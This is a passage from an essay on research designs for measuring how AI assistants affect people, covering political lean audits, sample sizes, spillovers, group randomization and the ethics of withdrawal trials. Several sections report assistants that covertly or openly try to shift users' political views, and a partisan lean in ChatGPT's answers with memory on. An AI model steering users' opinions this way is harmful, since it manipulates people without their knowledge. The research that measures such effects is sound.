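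A Princeton audit found that the emphasis depends partly on who asks. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, collected in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension asked political questions through each user's own account, repeating each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden from them.

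With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 SD further toward the user's own party. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked whom to vote for. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the lean seems to have come from what the answers emphasized.

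The audit measured answers, and nobody tested whether they changed users' views. The 0.10 SD figure is also relative to how much answers vary, so it does not imply that opinions would move by 0.10 SD. Still, a lean in this direction creates a problem for any experiment that measures only average opinion.

Suppose that, without an assistant, Democrats' average support for a policy is 70 out of 100 and Republicans' is 30. Personalized answers then move Democrats to 72 and Republicans to 28. If the parties are equally large, average support is 50 in both cases, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 44. Taking the assistant away might reverse this, yet a comparison of average support would find nothing. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring each person relative to their own side:

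*own-side score = support − 50 for Democrats, and 50 − support for Republicans*

The average score is 22 with the assistant and 20 without it, so the effect appears as a drop of 2 points. On issues where Republicans are more supportive, the signs are reversed. Researchers should record people's party before the break, in case the break changes it. Allcott and colleagues left people who lean toward neither party out of their measures of polarization.

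The covert persuasion experiment shows how much this scoring can matter. Velez and colleagues counted movement toward whichever side the assistant argued. Opponents of basic income became 0.057 SD more favorable, and supporters became 0.022 SD less favorable. If the researchers had measured only average support, they would have found an effect of less than 0.01 SD, because these changes would have nearly canceled out.

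Own-side scores have the opposite weakness. If an assistant moved everyone 2 points toward the Democratic position, Democrats' scores would rise by 2, Republicans' would fall by 2, and the average would stay the same. Researchers therefore need to report both kinds of score.

Researchers should also separate the results by assistant, because different products may shift users' views in different directions. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test that forced two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, since ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone when people asked through their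 own accounts. But if even a small part of the difference carries over to ordinary answers, pooling Grok and ChatGPT users could make two real, opposing effects average out to zero.

### How many people an experiment would need

Small effects require large experiments. Let *d* be the true effect in standard deviations and *n* the number of people in each group. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary from one random assignment to another, is about √(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to pass the 5% threshold, plus 0.84 to pass it four times out of five). Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

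*n = 15.7 / d²*

Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD therefore takes 1,570 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the estimates for hostility between parties in 2020, takes about 17,400. The Stanford-led trial, with just over 300 per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 SD or more in a comparison of this kind.

The average effect of giving up an assistant will probably be small because many people never ask it about politics. If only some users do, and nobody else's views change, then:

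*average effect = share who consult AI about the election × change in their views*

The Princeton group cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. The share is probably higher among people who use assistants than among all adults. In the UK in 2024, 32% of chatbot users looked for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The table is based on the assumption that consulting an assistant moves these people's views by 0.20 SD.

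| Share of users who consult AI about the election | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.016 SD | 61,000 |
| 32% | 0.064 SD | 3,800 |
| 40% | 0.08 SD | 2,500 |

The assumed effect of 0.20 SD is generous, because it is slightly larger than the effect Velez and colleagues found when they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was trying to influence them.

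The shares may also be too high for a short experiment, because someone who asked a single political question in the spring would lose no political conversations in a two-week withdrawal in September. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

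On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations over about eight weeks were about the midterms. Participants averaged about 0.12 such conversations every two weeks, so a two-week break would have prevented one for at most 12% of them. If missing it changed their views by 0.20 SD, the average effect would be 0.024 SD, and the experiment would need about 27,000 people per group to detect it. It would need fewer just before the election, when more people ask about the midterms. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of Claude conversations rose by about 20%.

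### Making the experiment more sensitive

Researchers could recruit people who already ask assistants about politics, identifying them from past conversations they agree to share. If 80% of participants consulted an assistant about the election during the experiment, and the views of those who did moved by 0.20 SD, the average effect would be 0.16 SD and about 610 people per group would be enough to detect it. The result would apply only to people who already ask assistants about politics. Velez and colleagues note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions are often the hardest to change. County council races and unfamiliar ballot measures may leave more room for change, because even engaged voters know little about them.

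Measuring opinions before the break also reduces the required sample. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by about 1 − *r*². Political opinions are stable, so the reduction can be large. With *r* = 0.9, researchers need only 19% as many people. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income up to six times before the experiment and adjusted for the answers. With 2,566 people in their main comparison, they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, for which the simple formula requires 6,280 people per group. Adjustment works less well for news quizzes, because researchers can't ask beforehand about events that haven't happened yet. They would have to adjust for general political knowledge instead.

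Researchers could also withdraw only political answers, using a browser extension that blocks an assistant's replies to questions about elections and policy. More people would agree to this than to giving up ChatGPT altogether, and they could keep it up for months. Giving it up entirely could also change people's views indirectly, by leading them to work longer hours or see more of their friends, and blocking only political answers avoids this.

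This design would also allow researchers to randomize people when they first ask a political question. The software would randomly assign each person to have their political questions answered or not for the next few weeks. Because everyone in the comparison would have asked a political question, people who never discuss politics with an assistant would not dilute the effect. If losing the answers moved views by 0.20 SD, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect it. If people asked political questions at the rate seen on Velez and colleagues' platform, nearly 7,000 would have to install the extension to find 800 who asked one within two weeks, but only those who asked would need to take the final survey. Researchers could not get the same benefit by running an ordinary withdrawal experiment and then analyzing only the people who asked about politics, because the break itself affects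 who asks.

If a study blocked the assistant's political answers, participants would notice the refusals and might guess what the study was about. They could also put the same questions to a search engine and read its AI summary. The software would have to decide whether a question about rent or taxes is political. People may also absorb political ideas from conversations about household budgets.

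A less noticeable experiment could let all participants keep getting answers from ChatGPT but switch off its memory for a random half. This would test whether personalization widens the gap between parties. The Princeton results suggest that the answers would differ only slightly, so the effect on opinions would probably be even smaller.

### Results from one version and one election

Companies change their models often, sometimes because of elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the company's work to make Claude's political answers accurate and balanced before the midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions in 2026, although their accuracy was improving. If a withdrawal experiment found that people without ChatGPT held fewer false beliefs about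 voting rules, the next version of ChatGPT might no longer make the errors that caused the difference.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Before launching their platform, Velez and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 people in open conversations about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 moved views by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. Chance may explain some of this difference, but the difference is still a reason to record which model each participant uses and when it changes. Researchers who run their own platform can keep one version throughout the experiment, but they are then studying a product that people do not normally use.

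The size of the effect also depends on the election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes experiments in three countries with chatbots instructed to support a candidate. In the United States in 2024, about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland the following year. The difference may be because American voters had already heard about Trump for almost a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

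Giving up Facebook also had different effects on issue positions in 2018 and 2020, so a single experiment with assistants would not show whether its result holds in other elections. Repeating the experiment before a presidential race, a local election and a referendum, with the same questions about hostility and false beliefs, would help show how much the effect depends on what voters already know.

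## Effects that pass between people

Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still reads emails that colleagues wrote with it and competes for grades or promotions with people who use it. If a whole school or company gave it up at once, the effect on each person could be quite different. Felton makes the distinction precise by comparing a person's outcome, *Y*, under different arrangements:

*individual-scale effect = Y(self abstains, others use) − Y(nobody abstains)*

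*group-scale effect = Y(everyone abstains) − Y(nobody abstains)*

Both are averages over the population. The difference between them is *Y(everyone abstains) − Y(self abstains, others use)*, which is how much a person who has already given up the technology gains or loses when everyone else gives it up too. Felton compares this to smoking. A smoker who quits in a badly ventilated building full of smokers still breathes their smoke, and would benefit more if the neighbors also quit.

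A user deciding whether to take a break, or a parent deciding for one child, needs the individual-scale effect, because other people's use won't change. A regulator considering a ban needs the group-scale effect. An employer writing a rule for one company needs an effect at a scale between the two, since its competitors would keep their assistants.

Few participants in the Stanford-led trial are likely to have known each other. Its results are therefore close to individual-scale effects.

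### How other people's AI use reaches someone who has given it up

People who lose access to an assistant can still get its answers from friends. If someone without ChatGPT asks a friend about a tax rule, and the friend looks it up on ChatGPT, that person ends up believing what they would have believed with access. A trial that withdraws access from individuals therefore understates how much withdrawing it from a whole group would change beliefs.

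The trial may also understate the effect on loneliness. If everyone took the break, friends would also have questions and would sometimes start the conversation. Zhao and colleagues report that about 19% of the two-week group's open-ended answers described seeking more interaction with others. Those conversations also gave company to people outside the trial, whose loneliness it did not measure. But if everyone took the break, help could become scarcer. One person without an assistant can turn to colleagues whose assistants save them time, whereas in an office with no assistants, the best-informed colleague might spend all day answering questions. The trial would then understate how much work suffers when everyone goes without an assistant.

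AI-written work from colleagues also reduces the effect of giving up an assistant. An analyst who stops using AI still receives summaries and code that her colleagues made with it, so her output falls less than it would if the whole team stopped. She also still has to read any extra text they produce because AI makes writing easier. A trial of individuals understates both the help a team would lose and the reading it would avoid, so it could overestimate or underestimate the change in total working time.

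Competition has the opposite effect. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to AI raised essay scores by 0.34 SD. If a teacher grades on a curve, an average student who gives up AI while the rest of the class keeps it would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 37th. If the whole class gave it up, all the essays would be worse, but the average student would stay at the 50th. A trial that withdraws AI from individuals therefore overstates the harm that withdrawing it from everyone would do to grades and promotions, and probably the stress of falling behind as well.

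Employers and websites also adapt to widespread use. A manager may set deadlines that only people with an assistant can meet, and a public forum may have fewer recent answers because people now ask ChatGPT instead. Someone who gives up AI today must cope with both, so a trial of individuals overstates how hard life would be if nobody had AI and institutions had adjusted. Withdrawing AI from a whole office for two weeks would not solve this, because deadlines and forums would not change back that quickly. Felton notes that measuring the equivalent effects of social media would require a large part of a country to quit. Some adaptations, such as a school's switch from take-home essays to supervised exams, favor people without AI and make a trial of individuals understate the harm.

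### Students who would pay to get rid of TikTok

The best evidence that the two effects can differ in direction comes from social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed. They then named the payment they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they put a price on having all participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their choices could have real financial consequences.

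| Average payment that users required | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when others are leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| For everyone to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative amounts mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. By their own valuation, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform disappeared from campus. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average for TikTok falls further, to −$43, when students who did not use the app are included.

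The table can also be used to estimate how much students dislike being left out. On average, users value being on TikTok with everyone else $55 more than being off it while others stay, but $24 less than nobody having it. They therefore value being off it while others stay $79 less than nobody having it. When the researchers asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

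Students might want a platform gone simply because they dislike big technology companies or other people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which should do much less harm to people who don't use them. Students still placed a large positive value on everyone having maps. A more serious weakness is that the researchers promised a campus-wide deactivation only if two thirds of a university's students signed up. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely were keener still to see the platform go. The prices also reflect how students expected to feel on a campus without TikTok, and those expectations may be wrong.

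What people do instead of using a product also depends on whether others stop using it. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025) surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, just before a US ban on TikTok took effect. They randomly assigned each person one other app and asked how much they would need to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Each person answered for three situations: TikTok stays, they alone lose TikTok, and the ban removes it for everyone. People who value the other app more without TikTok see it as a substitute. The table shows the percentage of people who valued the other app more without TikTok than with it, minus the percentage who valued it less.

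| Other app | They alone lose TikTok | Everyone loses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 |
| Snapchat | slightly below zero | 14.8 |

Snapchat is mainly for messaging, so it replaces TikTok only if friends move there too. Something similar could happen with AI assistants. A forum where nobody answers is a poor substitute for ChatGPT, but it might become a good one if everybody lost ChatGPT and started posting questions there again.

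The same paper describes more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who together limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. They shifted 86% of the time they cut to other social apps, compared with 9% to 41% in earlier experiments with individuals. If that is right, people who quit one app together may free up less time than people who quit alone. But there was no randomized control group, and Bursztyn is the chief executive of NOMO, the company that supplied data for the study.

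### Parents who buy AI for their children but would ban it

The closest equivalent for generative AI concerns schoolwork. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which the share of teenagers in their state using AI ranged from 20% to 80%. The average price rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, and by more than 60% over the whole range.

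Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. The share was 57% in a random half of parents, whom the researchers also told about an experiment in which students' scores fell by nearly 20% on a later test without AI. This information made parents more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but barely changed what they would pay. This pattern fits the competition explanation, because a parent who thinks AI harms learning may still not want their child to be the only one without it.

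Parents might instead take other families' use as a sign that AI works well, in which case support for a ban should fall as more teenagers use AI. Support did not change detectably in two further experiments, but the larger one had only 674 parents and could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.

The evidence is weaker than for TikTok because the question about a ban was hypothetical, although parents made their subscription choices with real money at stake. The experiment also measured what parents want, not whether students would learn more if nobody had AI. Still, it suggests a problem with using prices to measure dependence on assistants. When Americans say how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month, the amount may partly reflect the disadvantage of going without them while everyone else keeps them.

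### Randomizing whole groups

Researchers can measure a group-scale effect directly by randomly assigning whole classes, offices or households to either give up the technology or keep it. The Indonesian polling firm SMRC and Princeton University tried this with social media. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports the results for 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals. The researchers asked 399 people to give up social media for a month on their own and 701 to do so together with any other willing adults in their household. The other 402 were a control group.

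On a 100-point scale of mental and emotional health, people assigned to quit alone improved by 0.8 points relative to the control group, and people assigned to quit with their household improved by 1.6. Only the second improvement was statistically significant. This does not show that quitting together works better, because SMRC compares each group only with the control group, and the household group was much larger, which made its estimate more precise. For depression, the improvement was slightly larger among people assigned to quit alone (2.1 points against 1.4). Other household members who took part also received 400,000 to 600,000 rupiah each, and the extra money may have improved moods at home. But Felton cites a working paper, apparently about the same trial, in which only about 33% of the other household members complied, so the effect of a whole household quitting could be larger.

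Group randomization is expensive because people in the same group resemble each other. Colleagues share a manager and the same busy weeks, so a hundredth person from one office adds much less information than a person from a new office. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by how much it inflates the variance of the estimate:

*variance inflation = 1 + (people per group − 1) × within-group correlation*

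With 100 people per group and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A trial that randomizes 200 offices with 20,000 people in total is therefore as precise as one that randomizes about 3,360 people individually (20,000 / 5.95). That is just enough people to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 SD, the size of the loneliness result.

Adding offices helps much more than adding people to each office. Doubling the number of offices would raise the effective sample size from 3,360 to about 6,720, while doubling their size would raise it only to about 3,650. For the same reason, researchers can save money by surveying just 20 people in each office. With 4,000 surveys instead of 20,000, the trial would be as precise as one with about 2,050 individually randomized people. However, all 100 people in each withdrawal office would still have to give up AI.

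Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people who give up AI. In a two-stage trial, they randomly assign a share to each office, then randomly choose who gives up AI within it. The table shows how loneliness might change, in SD, compared with offices where everyone keeps their assistant. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of the office giving up AI | People who give it up | People who keep it |
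|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 100% | −0.20 | (nobody) |

The −0.10 is close to the individual-scale effect, and the −0.20 is the group-scale effect. In the offices where half the staff give up AI, the people who keep it also become less lonely, perhaps because colleagues now ask them for help. If researchers ran an ordinary trial in just one of those offices, they would compare −0.15 with −0.05 and find an effect of −0.10, half the group-scale effect. They would not detect the spillover, because they would have no office without it for comparison.

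Randomizing whole groups works only if the groups are fairly separate. A student whose class has given up AI can still get answers from a friend in another class. Randomizing whole schools would reduce this problem, but a trial can include far fewer schools than classes. Felton also suggests randomizing small circles of close friends, who may account for most of the spillover. For AI assistants, the circle could be the few people each participant usually asks for help.

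### Bans and outages

Bans and outages sometimes remove an assistant from a whole group without an experiment. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italians lost it at the same time as most of their colleagues. But the two conflicting studies of programmers had to compare Italy with other countries, so anything else that happened in Italy that month, such as a public holiday, could distort their results. Italians could also use other AI tools or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. For freelancers competing with programmers abroad, the ban was more like an individual withdrawal, because their competitors kept ChatGPT. And because few employers had adapted to ChatGPT by spring 2023, the effect of losing it today could be very different.

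Outages allow researchers to compare the same people before, during and after the outage, or to compare them with users of another assistant. However, outages may be more likely when demand is unusually high. Many people can also switch to another assistant within minutes, and others may wait for the service to return. When Meta's services failed for six hours in 2021, use of other social media rose by 18.4%. Bursztyn and colleagues note in an earlier version of their TikTok paper that this is close to the 22.7% rise in an experiment that blocked Instagram for individuals. They suggest that six hours is too short for friends to coordinate a move elsewhere. Outages are therefore more useful for testing what people can do unaided, as in the customer-support study, than for measuring group-scale effects.

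School bans could help researchers study longer withdrawals. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. In New York, researchers could compare changes in middle-school and high-school results, then check whether other cities show the same difference. Los Angeles has no exempt grades, so researchers would have to compare it with other districts, which may change their own AI rules in the same year.

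These restrictions may also reduce AI use less than they seem to. In a national survey of school principals by Campos and Singleton (2026), students mainly used AI for homework help and writing, much of which they can do at home. If test scores did not change, it could be because students kept using ChatGPT in the evenings.

The large number of students does not make up for having only two districts. Under the variance formula, a group of any size counts for at most 1 / correlation independent people. If students' results within a district correlate at 0.001 because they share a curriculum and a budget, the whole district counts for at most 1,000 people. A district could provide much better evidence by lifting its ban in a few schools at a time, in random order, so that the schools still waiting serve as a randomized control group for those that got AI back early.

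### The case against trials of individuals, and for keeping them

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that trials of individuals often cannot answer questions about society. They describe social media as a complex system, in which interactions between people produce results that nobody could predict by adding up the effects on each person. In one Facebook experiment, a message that let users announce they had voted led directly to 60,000 additional votes and to another 280,000 through the users' friends, so measuring only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

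They also object that some effects do not reverse when the cause goes away, as Felton argues about quitting. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, turning on the algorithmic feed affected people who had not been using it, but turning it off had no effect on people who had. Their other objection about time is that effects can change direction. A two-week trial of quitting smoking would find irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits that take years to appear.

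Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to push estimates toward zero, so they reject the idea that the small effects in the 2020 Facebook experiments rule out large effects on society. Their objection is fair, but it does not show that the true effects are large. The direction of the error is also less predictable for AI assistants. When users compete, a trial that withdraws the assistant from individuals can overstate the harm of everyone giving it up. Students' valuations of TikTok changed sign when everyone would leave together, so the collective result could not be estimated by simply scaling the individual one.

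They also argue that trials on social networks break the standard assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Felton points out that this assumption needs to hold only among a trial's participants. Friends outside the trial can influence a participant without making the result wrong. The trial then correctly estimates what happens to someone who quits while everyone else carries on. Its loneliness result could therefore help one ChatGPT user decide whether to quit, but mislead a regulator considering limits for all users.

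Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that trials of individuals can help a person decide whether to take a break, since that person, like the trial participants, will still be surrounded by users. For questions about society, they recommend randomizing whole communities where possible and checking whether experiments and observational studies with different weaknesses agree. They also favor testing specific features that companies could change over testing the effect of social media as a whole.

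Trials of individuals also need about a sixth as many people as the trial of 100-person offices, and they can show which groups a larger trial should randomize. Researchers should randomize offices if people without ChatGPT mostly turn to colleagues, and households if they mostly turn to their partners and children. Randomizing households would be much cheaper because they are so small.

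## Ethics of taking an assistant away

Allcott and colleagues made the standard case for permitting a withdrawal experiment when they described the 2020 study. The participants were adults who gave informed consent and could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment. The researchers judged that the value of the knowledge outweighed the possible harms, which they considered no larger than those of ordinary life. The ethics board of NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, approved that study, and Stanford's board approved the later trial of AI assistants.

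These premises are harder to defend for an assistant. People who left Facebook in 2020 could still reach their friends on Messenger and WhatsApp. The Stanford-led trial blocked 36 assistants, so participants who complied had no close replacement. Two weeks without ChatGPT is a minor nuisance for someone who asks it for recipes, but a blind person who uses it to read letters may have to show private mail to a neighbor, and a freelancer may lose a client. Without a chatbot to ask, someone with a new symptom may see a doctor sooner or may do nothing. Someone who talks to a chatbot on bad nights may have nobody else to talk to then.

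Participants also consent before they know what they will need the assistant for. Someone may receive a frightening diagnosis or an urgent assignment in the second week. Many of the people with the most to lose will refuse to take part, but this protects only those who can foresee the problem. The freedom to resume using the assistant therefore protects participants more than the consent form does.

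Trials that randomize whole offices weaken consent further. If an employer enrolls an office, employees may worry that refusing will make them look uncooperative. Researchers should collect each person's decision privately and keep it from the employer, even though they will learn less about the effects of removing the assistant from a whole office if many people refuse.

### When users lose a chatbot against their will

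The best evidence on serious harm comes from companies that changed a chatbot without asking its users. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who mourned their companions and reported heartbreak. Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. About seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

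*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose fivefold on the Replika forum, from 0.13% of posts before the change to 0.65% after it, but a few distressed people could have written many of them. Replika users had also seen a romantic partner suddenly reject them, which is different from losing access to an assistant for two weeks.

The retirement of GPT-4o, which millions of people used through ChatGPT, is a closer comparison. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, for example for work. One user regretted not getting to say goodbye. The posts show that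 some users grieved, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because they came from only 381 accounts and all carried a protest hashtag.

Lai also found that posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to demand rights or a say in the decision (28%, against 15% of other posts). They were also somewhat more likely to express grief or betrayal (19% against 13%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Asking for consent first should therefore prevent much of the anger at being forced, but it may not prevent the sadness. Participants in an experiment at least know they will get the assistant back.

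### Screening, exemptions and stopping early

A small trial can miss rare harms. If none of the 306 people in the Stanford-led trial's two-week group had suffered a crisis, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1%. When none of *n* people has an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/*n*. Researchers therefore need safeguards even if earlier trials report no serious harm.

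| Use of the assistant | Possible safeguard | Cost to the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Work or study | Let people choose their dates around deadlines | Misses the weeks when they need the assistant most |
| Disability access | Leave that use unblocked | Measures only the loss of other uses |
| Urgent health questions | Allow them without loss of pay, and give contacts for medical advice | Reduces the difference in use between the groups |
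| Emotional support | Exclude people at high risk, and arrange support for others | Says little about the people most attached to a chatbot |

The University of Calgary study excludes people whose severe mental health conditions are unmanaged and people who cannot give informed consent. Diagnosis alone is a poor screening criterion, because someone without a diagnosis may still depend on a chatbot every night. Researchers could also ask applicants what they use the assistant for when they are distressed and whom they would contact if they couldn't reach it.

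Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them, but if the trial finds no harm among low-risk users, a company still cannot conclude that it can safely withdraw a model from everyone. When a company is going to retire a model anyway, researchers could study higher-risk users without causing the loss, offering them support and following their recovery.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies such events by their risks, and the factors it lists include how a company communicates a change and supports users through it. Researchers control both, so they could give participants a week to save important conversations and arrange other help. This would also reduce the disruption of the first days.

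Before the trial begins, researchers should set rules for ending the break early, for one participant or for everyone. Daily mood surveys can reveal that someone is getting worse, but only if a person reads the answers the same day. If a participant's mood fell sharply on two consecutive days, the researchers could call and offer to end the break with full pay. An independent committee could compare serious events between the groups and stop the whole trial if they were more common among people who had given up AI.

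Follow-up should include people who leave early. In the Stanford-led trial, 43 members of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, and they could include people who found the break unbearable. Zhao and colleagues also report that 8.8% of the group's open-ended answers described worse or mixed social interactions. This figure has no control group, so the break may not have caused these problems. However, an average fall in loneliness does not rule out harm to some people.

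### Children and teenagers

The Facebook, Stanford-led and Calgary studies provide no evidence about children. Results from adults are a poor substitute because children are still learning to write, reason and make friends. Research on minors could be especially useful, but the usual argument for allowing these experiments relies on adults deciding for themselves whether to take part.

If the participant is a child, researchers need the child's agreement as well as a parent's permission. Many American parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, and some may enroll their child to get them off ChatGPT. The child should be able to refuse or quit without the parent losing money. Researchers also need the school to agree not to penalize students for working without AI while their classmates still have it. Alternatively, they could schedule the withdrawal period during the holidays,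 though it would then reveal less about schoolwork.

Privacy may also conflict with safety if a teenager has told a chatbot about abuse at home or thoughts of suicide. Researchers should explain in advance which disclosures they would act on, and they should not routinely give parents access to the conversations. A first trial that blocks AI only for homework would be easier to justify than one that blocks every use.

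### Payment and the right to resume

Paying people for their time and inconvenience is fair, but payment can lead them to accept a risk they can't afford. Suppose a study offers two freelancers $80 each to give up ChatGPT for two weeks, and each has a one-in-four chance of losing a $300 job as a result. The expected loss is $75, slightly less than the payment. If one of them is behind on rent, that freelancer is more likely to accept and would suffer more from losing the job.

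Lowering the payment would not solve this, because some poorer people would still accept it and take the same risk for less money. It is better to reduce the risk first, by excluding people with important deadlines or letting participants use AI when they face a serious loss, and then to pay well. But larger payments give applicants a stronger reason to hide a health problem or deadline that would exclude them, so researchers shouldn't rely on screening alone.

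The way researchers pay participants also affects how free they are to resume using the assistant. In the Stanford-led trial, someone with an urgent question on day 13 could lose the whole $80 by asking ChatGPT. If researchers instead paid at the same rate by the day, $5.71 for each day without AI, that person would lose only that day's payment. Payment for completing surveys should not depend on abstaining.

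More participants would use the assistant when assigned to go without it if lapses carried a smaller penalty. If they used it as normal on one day in ten, the effect of assignment would shrink by about a tenth, and the experiment would need 23% more people to detect it (1 / 0.9² = 1.23). Recruiting that many more people seems reasonable if it lets participants use the assistant in an emergency.

Assigned-use experiments carry the opposite risk, because researchers ask people to use a product that may harm them, as daily personal conversations with AI seem to have done in the French trial. Withdrawal experiments have an ethical advantage if assistants are harmful, since one group gets a break and the other continues as before. Assigned-use experiments have the advantage if assistants are beneficial. Nobody knows beforehand whether an assistant will help or harm a particular person, so both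 designs need stopping rules, and researchers should tell new participants about harms found in earlier trials.

### Reading people's conversations

Conversations with an assistant can reveal far more than a record of how long someone spent on Facebook, including an illness, a debt or a plan to leave a spouse. They may also contain a colleague's email or a description of a friend's drinking, though neither the colleague nor the friend agreed to take part in a study. Removing names helps only a little, because "my sister, the village school's only teacher" still identifies someone.

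Some participants do not share their usage data. In the 2020 study, 29% of the Facebook participants agreed, for extra pay, to let researchers track their use of apps and websites. In the AI trial, about a quarter of the people who answered the follow-up survey did not share their ChatGPT records. Those who refuse may have the most sensitive conversations. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy were more than twice as likely as posts in general to mention privacy concerns.

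Researchers can often learn what they need without reading conversations.

| Less intrusive measure | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Daily message counts | Whether messages concerned work, health or personal matters |
| Software on the participant's computer that reports only topic totals | The chance to check its mistakes or use new categories later |
| Conversations that participants review and edit before sharing | Sensitive conversations, probably not at random |
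| Short diary entries | Uses that people forget or prefer not to mention |

Message counts are enough to check compliance and habit. Researchers studying political beliefs need counts of conversation topics, which software on the participant's own computer can produce. Researchers studying the accuracy of answers need some text, but they could ask only for the conversations about one election. Even a list of conversation titles can be revealing, so software that checks for new messages should record only their number and time.

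### Who controls the evidence

OpenAI helped pay the participants in the Stanford-led trial through a mental health research grant. Zhao and colleagues say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. One author works at Google DeepMind, and the lead author interned at Microsoft and Apple in 2026. The published result is unfavorable to ChatGPT, which is evidence against the grant having influenced it. But a company can still shape a field by choosing which researchers to fund, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid some questions.

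Meta had more influence over the 2020 study because it sent the invitations, switched off the accounts and supplied the platform data. Under the contract, Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics, whom it did not pay, had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. Outsiders still had to trust Meta to supply accurate data.

Around the same time, Meta was preparing its own withdrawal experiment, called Project Mercury. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from US school districts that are suing the company over harm to students. Their court filing, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), cites internal documents from late 2019 that describe a plan to have randomly chosen people stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. Meta would work with the survey company Nielsen and combine surveys with platform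 and phone records. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

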